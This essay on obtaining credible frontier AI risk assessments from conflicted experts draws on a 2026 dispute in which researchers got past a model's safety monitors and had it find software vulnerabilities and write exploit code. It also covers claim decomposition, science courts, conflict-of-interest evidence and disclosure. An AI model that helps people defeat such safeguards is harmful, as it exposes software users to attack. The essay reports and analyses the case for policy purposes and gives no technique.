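# Obtaining Credible AI Risk Assessments When Nearly All Experts Are Conflicted

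## Who judges frontier AI risk and what stake they have

A frontier AI risk assessment is an estimate of how likely the most capable AI systems are to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Regulators, judges, legislators and company boards need these assessments and usually have to rely on experts to make them. But most people who know these systems well work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies, depend on them for money or access, or have publicly argued that the dangers are grave or overblown. Courts and regulators in other fields have long faced the same problem and developed procedures for it, such as expert panels and formal hearings. Whether those procedures can work for AI depends first on who the experts are and what each of them stands to gain or lose.

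### A safety claim and its judges

The US government faced this problem in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5, a general-use version of a model whose hacking skills it had called too dangerous for the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main safeguard as a set of smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block hacking requests, tuned so cautiously that they also block many harmless ones.

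Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary about the findings on 11 June. The next day the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone. It argued that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained another filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

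An official who wanted a disinterested opinion that month would have struggled to find one. Anthropic's engineers knew the model best, but their employer had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and, GeekWire reported, planned to invest up to $20 billion more. OpenAI and Google could have checked Amazon's finding, but they stood to profit from a rival's absence. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and thought the government's response "way out of line" with it. She told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, that Anthropic had given her the report but was not paying her. The government had its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation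 (CAISI), but CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Any of these people may have judged honestly and well, but whichever of them the government believed, someone on the other side would have had a reason to doubt their judgment.

### Accuracy and acceptance

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems no more than a year behind the best. A developer is a company that trains such systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) prefers the definition of risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard, which is the probability and severity of harm to people. A more general standard, ISO 31000, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Under that definition, a developer could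 count a delayed product launch as a risk, and it is a poor fit for a regulator concerned with public safety.

Risk assessment covers three steps of the wider process that Ziosi and colleagues describe: identification of what could go wrong, analysis of how likely and how severe it would be, and evaluation of the result against criteria for what is tolerable. In the Fable case, Anthropic accepted that the model had produced what Amazon's researchers said it had. The dispute was over the analysis (how much this added to what an attacker could already do) and the evaluation (how much added danger justifies withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users). Neither question has a standard answer. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field, which they attribute to the speed of technical change. Without consensus, experts rely on their own judgment,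 which is where their interests can most influence an assessment.

A conflict of interest is a stake or tie that could sway an expert's judgment, whether or not it does, so calling an expert conflicted does not accuse them of misconduct. Evidence on how often conflicts change conclusions matters when deciding whom to exclude. A prior commitment is a public position or line of work that gives an expert a reason, financial or not, to favour one answer. Someone who has published for ten years on the danger of AI-assisted hacking has one, and so does someone who has spent those years calling the danger hype. Disclosure forms that cover only money will miss both.

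A credible assessment is one that is likely to be accurate and that people on different sides have reason to accept. A procedure can deliver either property without the other. The June order may have been right about the danger, but it gave Anthropic little reason to accept it. Ma (2026), in *'It's not a jailbreak'*, reported that Anthropic agreed the government should be able to block unsafe AI, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, and complained that this one fell short. Both parties accepted the settlement of 30 June, but outsiders had little means of telling whether it was correct. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but if that was also true of the old ones, the reason for the order is unclear.

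Acceptance in this sense requires that a fair-minded member of the losing side, knowing how the assessors were chosen and what they saw, would have no good reason to dismiss the result, even if they disliked it.

### Where the expertise sits

Counts of people, models and machines all show that expertise and resources are concentrated in industry, though to different degrees. According to survey data in the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), 288 of the people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024 went into industry, 145 into universities and only nine into government. Industry's share among these three destinations fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, and Stanford HAI attributes all of the growth since 2022 to universities. These figures track frontier expertise only loosely, because they cover new graduates and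 "industry" includes many employers that don't train frontier systems.

The figures for models are more lopsided. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, companies produced 87 on their own, universities produced one, and collaborations and other bodies produced the rest. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) account for 42. The research group Epoch AI compiles the list by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that it is not a complete count, but a gap of 87 to one would remain large under many other definitions of "notable". The developers of 80 of the 95 models withheld the training code, which limits how far outside researchers can check safety claims.

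Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these five companies for their computing power. The 71% is not the frontier developers' own share, since Epoch AI also calculates that most AI computing power probably does not go to them. But because these five own so much of it, an outside expert who wants to repeat a large experiment will most likely have to rent or borrow machines from a company that also builds frontier AI or supplies those who do.

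When the public cannot use the newest systems, people outside the developer can gain first-hand knowledge of them only if a party to the dispute invites them. Anthropic first released Mythos in April 2026 to 12 launch partners, all American technology or financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft. It later added some 40 software companies, then proposed 111 more organisations, which the government approved. OpenAI also released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

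### What the experts stand to gain or lose

Salary and shares are the most obvious stakes. An employee with shares in a developer loses money when a regulator holds up a release, and so has a reason to find the model safe. Shares in a competitor create the opposite incentive. Amazon, however, raised the alarm about a company in which it had invested billions, contrary to what its shareholding would suggest. Jassy told the Treasury secretary that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him, and Amazon said that governments often consult it on security because it is a large cloud provider. Amazon also has cloud customers to protect from hackers, which may have been its motive.

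AI developers can also profit from warning about risk. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The charge is that such warnings lead to rules that established companies can afford to follow but newcomers cannot. This may be unfair to Anthropic, but the incentive is real enough that even a developer's admission that its technology is dangerous cannot be treated as entirely against its own interest.

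People who have never taken a developer's money may still hope to work for one. Most new PhDs go into industry, so a young researcher who criticises a developer is criticising a likely employer, and professors have students who need jobs. Past jobs matter too. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House had Collin Burns removed as head of CAISI after it realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. His successor, Chris Fall, came from the nonprofit MITRE and left after three months, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing, in both directions, but in a field this small that would leave many capable people idle.

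Academics have a stake in research grants and computing credits. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies had higher citation impact and were more insular than papers with public funding or none. A well-cited paper need not favor its sponsor, but it can influence which questions the field studies. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), most scientists know to declare payments and stocks, but they vary in whether they disclose past funding, privileged data and joint work with a company. Government testers have a stake too, since Anthropic promised them "a significant compute allocation" and staff to work beside them in the announcement that closed the Fable dispute.

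Third-party assessors, the outside organisations that test a developer's systems or check its claims, depend on the developer for future access. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can "substantially influence" when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. An assessor who publishes a harsh finding may therefore worry about losing access to the next model, no matter who pays for the assessment. Assessors also have an incentive in the other direction, because their income depends on people believing there is something to assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a rapid expansion of auditing, and its contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, both of which test frontier models. Those staff may be entirely right, but they are arguing for more of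 the work their employers do.

Philanthropic funding of safety groups creates a similar bias. Donors who give because they think AI is dangerous tend to support groups that agree, and a group that concluded the danger was slight would weaken its own case for funding. Even if staff report their results honestly, the donors' choice of groups still introduces bias. A donor with a fortune in AI shares could have the opposite bias, or both at once.

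Reputation can commit an expert to a position as strongly as money can. During the Fable dispute, security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris, one of the signers, explained that they were staking their reputations on the view that nothing in the Amazon report could justify "kneecapping our defenses". This is a prior commitment, because it states a conclusion that the evidence in the disputed report could not change. It is a respectable policy judgment, since one may think defenders need the model so badly that no plausible finding would justify the controls, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the finding was. People who have built careers on warnings have the same problem, because backing down in public would hurt their reputations about as much.

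Governments also have a stake in the risks they judge. The US Department of Commerce charges CAISI with evaluating models, but also with helping to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards" and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. When the department partly relaxed the Mythos order, its spokesman told Fortune (2026) that it had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI" while safeguarding security. The government has reason to restrict models because it fears China's access to the same capabilities, and reason to release them because it wants to stay ahead of China. It is also a customer. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos against adversaries, while the Pentagon labels the company a supply-chain risk. In a letter that Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published, Representative Ro Khanna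 cited reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall and that CAISI had been unable to publish some of its work. Foreign governments have their own interests. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, and lost it within days of being offered it.

These stakes pull in different directions, sometimes within the same person, so a reader can't correct for them by adjusting every assessment the same way. There is also no reason to expect them to cancel out, because nothing makes the money, jobs and reputations on each side equal.

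### Trusting, excluding and counting

Relying on the developer's own assessment is the easiest option, and sometimes that assessment will be accurate. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If so, Amazon's finding showed little new danger. But Anthropic chose the models, ran the comparison and wrote up the results while it had a stock market listing and its two best products at stake. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can seldom tell from public information whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings, and that self-assessment has a poor record in other industries. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also developing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (techniques that get round a model's safeguards). Anthropic's proposal scores how much capability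 a technique adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily one could find it. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic had just defended itself on the first of them, so it is reasonable to want someone else to set the thresholds.

Excluding everyone with a stake fails for a different reason, which is that conflicted experts often hold facts nobody else has. Strictly applied, the rule would have excluded Amazon's report, which contained the finding that started the inquiry. It would also have excluded Anthropic's comparison with other models, which was the most relevant reply, and the engineers who built the new filter. The people left would have had no conflicts, but also no access to the evidence. A fact that others can check is no less true because an interested party supplied it.

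Counting expert votes can cancel out biases when the voters are many, reasonably competent and independent of one another. More than a hundred security experts asked the government to rescind the Fable order, but Moussouris said she was the only outside expert to have read the report behind it, according to Techzine. On the other side, at least five companies besides Amazon had called officials before the shutdown, but one can learn equally little from their number without knowing what each had tested. The result also depends on who votes. Industry supplied 37% of the 102 witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress in 2025 and universities 15%, Stanford HAI found, so a poll of witnesses would partly measure who gets invited.

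If *n* experts are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, their average is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent opinions. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts are worth just under two independent opinions, and a thousand would be hardly any better. Experts who share a profession, need the same tool and rely on the same account of a report they haven't seen are unlikely to be anywhere near independent. The government would probably have learned more from a second outside reader of the Amazon report, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, than from another hundred signatures.

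## Turning a disputed risk into questions experts can answer

No one is an expert on every part of the question "Is this model too dangerous to release?" The answer depends partly on what the model can do, which engineers can test. It also depends on what criminals would do with it, which those engineers may know very little about. Finally, it depends on how much danger the public should accept, and engineers have no more authority on that than anyone else. An expert who answers the whole question has to fill the gaps with opinion, and listeners can't tell which parts are opinion. It is better to split the dispute into separate claims and take each one to people who are competent to judge it.

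### Four types of claim

Claims about capability concern what a model can do with its safeguards off, when someone tries to get the most out of it. Direct tests can settle many of them. For example, a tester can give the model a simulated company network and record how often it breaks in, what that costs and how much human help it needs. The people competent to judge these claims are those who build and run such tests, including the developer's own staff. The staff's conflict of interest matters less if another team can repeat the work. A success is stronger evidence than a failure, because a tester with better tools or a bigger budget might have succeeded with the same model.

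People who are good at defeating safeguards should judge whether they hold, and these are often not the people who built them. Their evidence is a record of attempts, including the time and access each attacker had. One working bypass proves that the safeguards can be defeated, but failed attempts only put an upper limit on how often attackers succeed. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, so after 300 failures the rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so even this limit can understate the risk.

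Claims about harm concern how likely it is and how large it would be. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break AI-assisted cybercrime into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They estimate these factors first for attackers with little or no AI, then for attackers with AI of a given ability. Developers usually add precautions when a model passes a capability threshold, mostly without making such estimates. Murray and colleagues object that nobody has measured the risk itself, so nobody can tell whether the precautions reduce it enough.

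The evidence on harm is indirect and comes from crime records, past attacks and expert estimates. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one of Murray and colleagues' scenarios, and they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some of that gap is to be expected, because probabilities can't exceed one. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now, but hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree. Cybercrime specialists, insurers and people who respond to attacks are the natural judges of this evidence, since building an AI model gives an engineer no special insight into how many criminals will want to use it.

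Deciding how much risk is acceptable means judging what people should tolerate and in return for what. Evidence about the consequences can inform that judgment but can't settle it, so the decision belongs to whoever has the legal authority to make it and must answer to the public for it. In the process Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before anyone analyses the risk. Developers can be vague about their criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 3% for how well it had defined its risk tolerance. The company had said it would not tolerate certain risks of "severe harm", without saying what counted as severe. The review pointed out that the company will apply some tolerance whether or not it writes it down.

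### The case for separating facts from values

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz was the best-known advocate of keeping the last type of claim apart from the others. He proposed a "science court" to hear disputes over scientific facts. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces the idea to a 1967 article in which Kantrowitz described "mixed decisions", which combine unsettled science with moral and political choices. Kantrowitz wanted scientists to settle the scientific part and leave the choices to others.

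Kantrowitz's later argument, in *The Separation of Facts and Values* (1995), is mostly about power. If the people who decide what to do also state the facts, they will be tempted to shade the facts to suit the policy, especially when their audience has no first-hand knowledge. A disagreement about values then looks like a matter of expertise, and the public loses its say. The Commerce Department invites this suspicion in the Fable dispute because it is both tester and regulator. Kantrowitz cited David Hume's point that one cannot deduce what ought to be done from what is the case. Every decision therefore needs a value judgment as well as facts, and Kantrowitz wanted that judgment made openly. He thought that "you can better separate facts and values if you try", though he did not expect the separation to be perfect.

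### The objection

Critics replied that values enter before the scientists start work. Barry Casper argued in 1976 that choosing which questions matter is not, in general, independent of political judgments, and Jurs counts the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin among those who agreed. *Which Scientist Do You Believe?* (Field 1995) gives an example of why the choice matters. If fear of electromagnetic fields lowers the price of houses near a power line, the owners have lost money whether or not the fields are harmful. A panel of biologists could correctly determine whether the fields are harmful without helping to settle a claim for that loss.

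The standard of proof is a harder problem. *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions* (Cranor, 1993) examines how regulators decide whether a chemical causes cancer. Research scientists mainly guard against false positives, where they announce an effect that isn't there. A health agency has more to fear from false negatives, because people go on being exposed to a poison it has passed as safe. By convention, researchers usually accept a result only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Cranor compares this to the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt", whereas a civil court asks only what is more likely than not. The comparison is loose, since a significance level is not the probability that a conclusion is wrong, but the same data can still count as positive or negative depending on the cut-off. Scientists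 who report "not enough evidence" may therefore be applying a standard that keeps the chemical on sale, without anyone having chosen that outcome.

Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency got into trouble by trying to separate scientific questions from policy ones. When it reviewed its ozone limit in the late 1970s, it insisted that the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a policy matter outside its scientific advisers' remit, which led to a lawsuit and criticism from scientists. In the next review, the agency let its advisers discuss the definition, and they came to support several of its contested choices. Jasanoff acknowledges that the agency had also improved its methods by then, so the change of approach can't fully explain the advisers' support. She would keep scientists and policymakers in separate institutions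 but thinks rigidly dividing their questions does more harm than good. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, goes further and argues that scientific reasoning logically requires value judgments even in its internal stages, though she thinks it can still be objective.

### How much of the separation survives

Allan Mazur, a sociologist who worked with Kantrowitz, thought the critics had confused a philosophical difficulty with a practical one. Mazur (1993), *The Science Court*, reports that separating questions of fact from questions of value never caused serious trouble in small trials of the procedure, and calls the objection "a red herring". He argues that only the values the two sides disagree about need to be removed from the statement of facts. If both sides think cancer is bad, that value can stay in without biasing the statement.

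One of these trials, described in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981), concerned high-voltage power lines. Mazur passed written claims back and forth between two scientists who thought the lines might be dangerous and four experts who did not. The two critics of the lines first asserted that no likely biological effect "can be shown to be nonhazardous", which no experiment could refute. After the other side complained, they claimed instead that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, stress and other listed respects. Two of the opposing experts found this specific enough to say they disagreed, while a third still thought it almost impossible to judge.

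This is encouraging but modest evidence. Mazur refereed the test he was promoting, and his two co-authors were the critics of the lines. The trial also did not address Cranor's problem, because the revised claim did not include the level of statistical significance that would count as a difference. Mazur and colleagues suggest adding one, but choosing it requires the value judgment.

A decision-maker can at least make that choice in public instead of leaving it to the experts. Suppose that withholding a safe model would cause society a loss of *C*, that releasing a dangerous one would cause a loss of *H*, and that the experts put the probability of danger at *p*. The expected loss is *pH* from releasing the model and (1 − *p*)*C* from withholding it, so to minimize expected loss, the decision-maker should withhold the model when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If the two mistakes are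 equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If releasing a dangerous model is nine times worse, it is 10%. The experts need only estimate *p*, and the decision-maker can weigh the two mistakes without knowing how to break into a network. Two people who disagree about the release can also find out whether they disagree about the danger or about which mistake is worse.

Testers can report the figure they measured and leave the decision-maker to add a safety margin in a separate, visible step. If the testers build their own caution into the figure, someone else may add more without knowing that it already includes a margin.

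Some value judgments remain, since someone still has to define "dangerous" and choose what to test. For those decisions, Jasanoff's advice to let experts and officials talk back and forth seems better than Kantrowitz's. Cranor also says his objection is strongest when the facts are at the frontier of knowledge, the two kinds of mistake have very different costs, cautious scientific standards favour one side, and the speed of the decision matters. Frontier AI fits this description well, but which side the standards favour depends on the law. A demand for strong proof favours the developer if a regulator must prove danger to stop a release, but it favours delay if the developer must prove safety.

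### An invented release decision

In this invented case, a developer called Tarn wants to put its newest model, Tarn 3, on general release. Tarn's own tests show that the model is very good at breaking into computer networks when its safeguards are off. Tarn says the safeguards, a set of filters that block hacking requests, are enough. A regulator can approve, delay or restrict the release. The dispute can be broken into eight claims.

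| | Claim | Type | Status | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With safeguards off, Tarn 3 breaks into a specified test network in at least 10 of 20 runs, for under $1,000 a run | Capability | Measurable now | Runs by a team outside Tarn |
| 2 | No model already available to the public manages more than 2 of 20 | Capability | Measurable now | The same test on other models |
| 3 | Ten skilled attackers with ordinary accounts and 200 hours each cannot get the release version to do it | Safeguards | Measurable now | A record of their attempts |
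| 4 | Nobody will publish a bypass in the first six months that works for more than a week | Safeguards | Forecastable | The history of earlier models |
| 5 | Criminals will use Tarn 3 in at least 100 successful attacks in the first year | Harm | Forecastable | Crime records and specialists' estimates |
| 6 | Release will add no more than $50 million to that year's damage, after subtracting attacks that defenders prevent with the model | Harm | Forecastable | Estimates of each factor, with and without release |
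| 7 | An extra $50 million of expected damage a year is acceptable, given the model's benefits | Acceptable risk | For the decision-maker | Costs, benefits and public views |
| 8 | If the evidence on the other claims is inconclusive, the release should wait | Acceptable risk | For the decision-maker | The costs of each kind of mistake |

Tarn's claim that the safeguards are "enough" is not in the table because it combines several questions. It depends on how well the filters work, how long they will last, how much damage would follow if they failed, and how much damage is tolerable. Tarn's engineers know a great deal about how well the filters work, but they have no special standing to say how much damage is tolerable.

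Whether Claim 2 is true depends on the baseline, and choosing one is not a purely technical decision. Tarn 3 may add little danger compared with the best model already on sale, but a lot compared with a world without such models. If every developer compares its new model with its latest rival, the total danger can rise a long way even though no single release appears to add much. The regulator should therefore set the baseline before anyone runs the tests.

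Some of the forecasts are easier to check than others. Investigators could count at least some of the attacks in claim 5 a year later. Nobody can directly observe the damage in claim 6, because it is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without the release, but experts can show how they estimated it. Suppose one expert, leaving aside attacks that defenders prevent, expects 50 criminal groups to make 20 attempts each if Tarn 3 stays off the market, with a 2% success rate and $1 million of damage per success, which comes to $20 million a year. With Tarn 3 on the market, the expert expects 60 groups, 30 attempts each and a 3% success rate, which comes to $54 million. The increase is $34 million, which is within the limit in claim 7. A second expert accepts all these figures except the 60 groups, and expects the release to attract 600. That makes the total $540 million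 and the increase $520 million, far over the limit. The experts disagree only about how many criminal groups would use the model. More tests of the model would not settle that, so the regulator needs a specialist in cybercrime.

### True answers that mislead

Suppose the regulator instead asks Tarn's chief scientist, "Is there any evidence that the safeguards can fail?" The scientist says there is none. If Tarn's testers have tried 30 times to get past the safeguards and failed every time, this is true, but those results are also consistent with a success rate of nearly 10%. The question put the burden of proof on anyone who fears the release, and the scientist only had to accept that framing. Cranor similarly worried that a panel could truthfully report that scientists cannot conclude that a chemical causes cancer in humans, and that the public could easily take this to mean the chemical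 is safe.

An expert from a rival company can do the same in the other direction. If asked whether criminals could use Tarn 3 to attack a hospital, this expert can truthfully say yes, although the same is true of a laptop. Mazur and colleagues found a similar device in the dispute over supersonic aircraft, where an opponent proposed the claim that emissions would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent". Even a tiny reduction would make that claim true.

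An expert can also make a risk look larger or smaller by choosing the units. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, note that the same technology can look more or less risky depending on how one measures the risk. Suppose users have a billion conversations a year with the model, and one in a million produces something harmful. Tarn could report the one-in-a-million rate, while a critic could report a thousand harmful outputs a year.

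A rule against false statements would not help here, since everyone has told the truth. Instead, the regulator should word the question to specify who is attacking, with what resources, compared with what and over what period, and what result would count against the claim. "How many of the 30 attempts succeeded, and what success rate can you rule out with 95% confidence?" is much harder to answer misleadingly than "Is there any evidence?" The regulator should also ask what the expert does not know, which Kantrowitz thought was the most important fact to keep from being obscured.

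The regulator's wording can also be slanted, so both sides should see the questions before anyone answers them. Field wants advocates with technical and legal training to frame the factual issues, so that scientists aren't asked questions that are not theirs to decide. At a conference he describes, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that the people affected by a decision should also have a say in the framing. For Tarn 3, those people would include hospitals, which might well ask how long their systems would be down. The dollar figures in the table could easily understate the harm from that downtime.

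## Deciding which conflicts disqualify an expert

Once the questions are ready, the regulator has to decide who may answer them. It can't exclude every expert with a conflict of interest, but it can't ignore the conflicts either, so it needs to know how much each kind shifts experts' conclusions. The best evidence comes from medicine, where companies have long paid for research on their own products.

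### How far conflicts shift conclusions

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with those that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If each result occurred in half of the other studies, they would occur in about 64% and 67% of the manufacturers' studies, respectively.

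The manufacturers' studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets the treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Cochrane infers an industry bias that the standard checks miss. Part of the gap may arise because companies mostly test products they already expect to succeed, and the comparison can't separate that from slanted reporting. Either way, a regulator who finds nothing wrong with a developer's test methods hasn't ruled out bias, which can also enter through the choice of test and the wording of the conclusion.

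Newer data show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than for trials in general, because researchers tend to cite successes. The gap between them is therefore more informative than the figures themselves.

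Studies of votes come closer to a regulator's problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no financial ties, those whose only tie was to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, and those who sat on its advisory board but no competitor's had 4.97 times the odds. If members with no ties vote for the company 60% of the time, these ratios imply about 69% and 88% for the other two groups.

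Members with ties to both the company and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Pham-Kanter concludes that exclusive ties are associated with bias but mixed ties aren't. This is plausible, because an expert who takes money from several rivals depends less on any one of them, but the evidence is thin. A calculation from the reported p-values (0.03 and 0.48) shows that the difference between 1.49 for exclusive ties and 1.16 for mixed ties is small enough to be chance.

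Companies may also recruit advisers who already like their drugs, in which case the money didn't cause the votes. That matters when deciding whether to ban the payments, but much less when choosing a panel, because the adviser leans towards the company either way.

Other studies of FDA committees have found less evidence that financial ties affect votes. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* mentions two earlier studies, with less data, that found no significant link. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review, calls the evidence on committee members mixed. It found a much stronger pattern among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

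None of these figures comes from AI. The 2025 finding that papers with Big Tech funding get more citations is about their influence, not whether their conclusions favor the sponsor. The medical figures are therefore a rough guide, and they could easily be too low for AI. Speaking fees are a small part of a doctor's income, whereas an early employee of a frontier developer may have almost all their wealth in its shares.

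### What disclosure achieves

Nearly every policy on conflicts relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency*. Disclosure is easy and excludes nobody. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* with a game in which volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar, each with help from an adviser who had seen the jar from closer up. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Some of those paid for high guesses had to disclose this, and they exaggerated more than those who did not. The volunteers discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough, so disclosure could leave them worse off than if they had not known about the conflict.

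In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers expect their advice to be discounted and inflate it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel free to push harder because they have given fair warning.

In some laboratory experiments, however, feedback, penalties or social norms reduced the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the experiments with good results often made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain co-wrote the studies with pessimistic results and so has a prior commitment, but the reply is partly convincing. A Tarn engineer who sincerely overrates the filters is not lying, and a regulator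 who learns about the engineer's shares still doesn't know how many percentage points to take off the engineer's estimate. Disclosure seems to work better on experts who can still avoid the conflict. When experimenters let advisers turn down a conflict, many did so rather than disclose it. A regulator who announces years ahead that panel members must publish their ties may therefore get members with fewer ties.

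Disclosure is also more useful to someone who can act on it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks projects for making AI systems more secure. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and two of those three hold shares in the company. The paper's disclosure statement says that Irregular staff helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings, and it lists the recommendations that could expand the company's market. One of these, a set of specifications for top-tier security testing, ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

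The research institute RAND gave the full statement to peer reviewers who had no financial interest in the organisations affected. It asked them whether the methods could systematically favour the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is better than a footnote, which leaves readers to guess how much to discount the findings, because reviewers can demand changes. But the statement doesn't include the reviewers' answers, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra scrutiny changed anything. RAND could publish those answers with almost no effort.

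### The trade-off between bias and ignorance

Excluding conflicted experts reduces bias but usually also loses knowledge. A simple model shows when excluding them is worthwhile. Suppose *n* experts each estimate the percentage chance that someone will publish a lasting bypass of Tarn 3's filters within six months. Each estimate differs from the truth by a shared bias *b* plus an individual error with standard deviation *s*. If the individual errors are independent, averaging the estimates reduces those errors but not the bias, so the expected squared error of the average is *b*² + *s*²/*n*.

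Suppose the choice is between insiders who know the filters well (*s* = 10) but all lean 10 points in Tarn's favour (*b* = 10), and outsiders who have no bias but know much less (*s* = 30). The table gives the expected squared error for each group and for two variations.

| Panel | *b* | *s* | 4 experts | 9 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 10 | 10 | 125 | 111 |
| Outsiders, independent errors | 0 | 30 | 225 | 100 |
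| Outsiders whose errors have correlation 0.2 | 0 | 30 | 360 | 260 |
| Outsiders after a briefing from insiders | 5 | 15 | 81 | 50 |

The biased insiders do better on a panel of four, the two groups tie at eight, and the ignorant but unbiased outsiders do better from nine up. In general, the outsiders do better once *n* exceeds the difference between the two groups' values of *s*², divided by *b*². Adding people never reduces a shared bias, so conflicts do relatively more damage on a large panel than on a small one. A regulator who can find only four competent people should therefore accept more conflict than one who can choose among forty.

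The outsiders' advantage depends on their making different mistakes from one another. If they rely on the same sources, as the signers of the Fable letter probably did, the second term becomes *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, where *r* is the correlation between any two experts' errors. This term never falls below *rs*², however many experts are added. With a correlation of 0.2, that minimum is 180, so no number of outsiders could match even four insiders whose errors are independent. If the insiders' errors also have a correlation of 0.2, nine insiders score 129, about half the outsiders' 260. An error that everyone shares acts much like a bias, but disclosure forms don't cover it.

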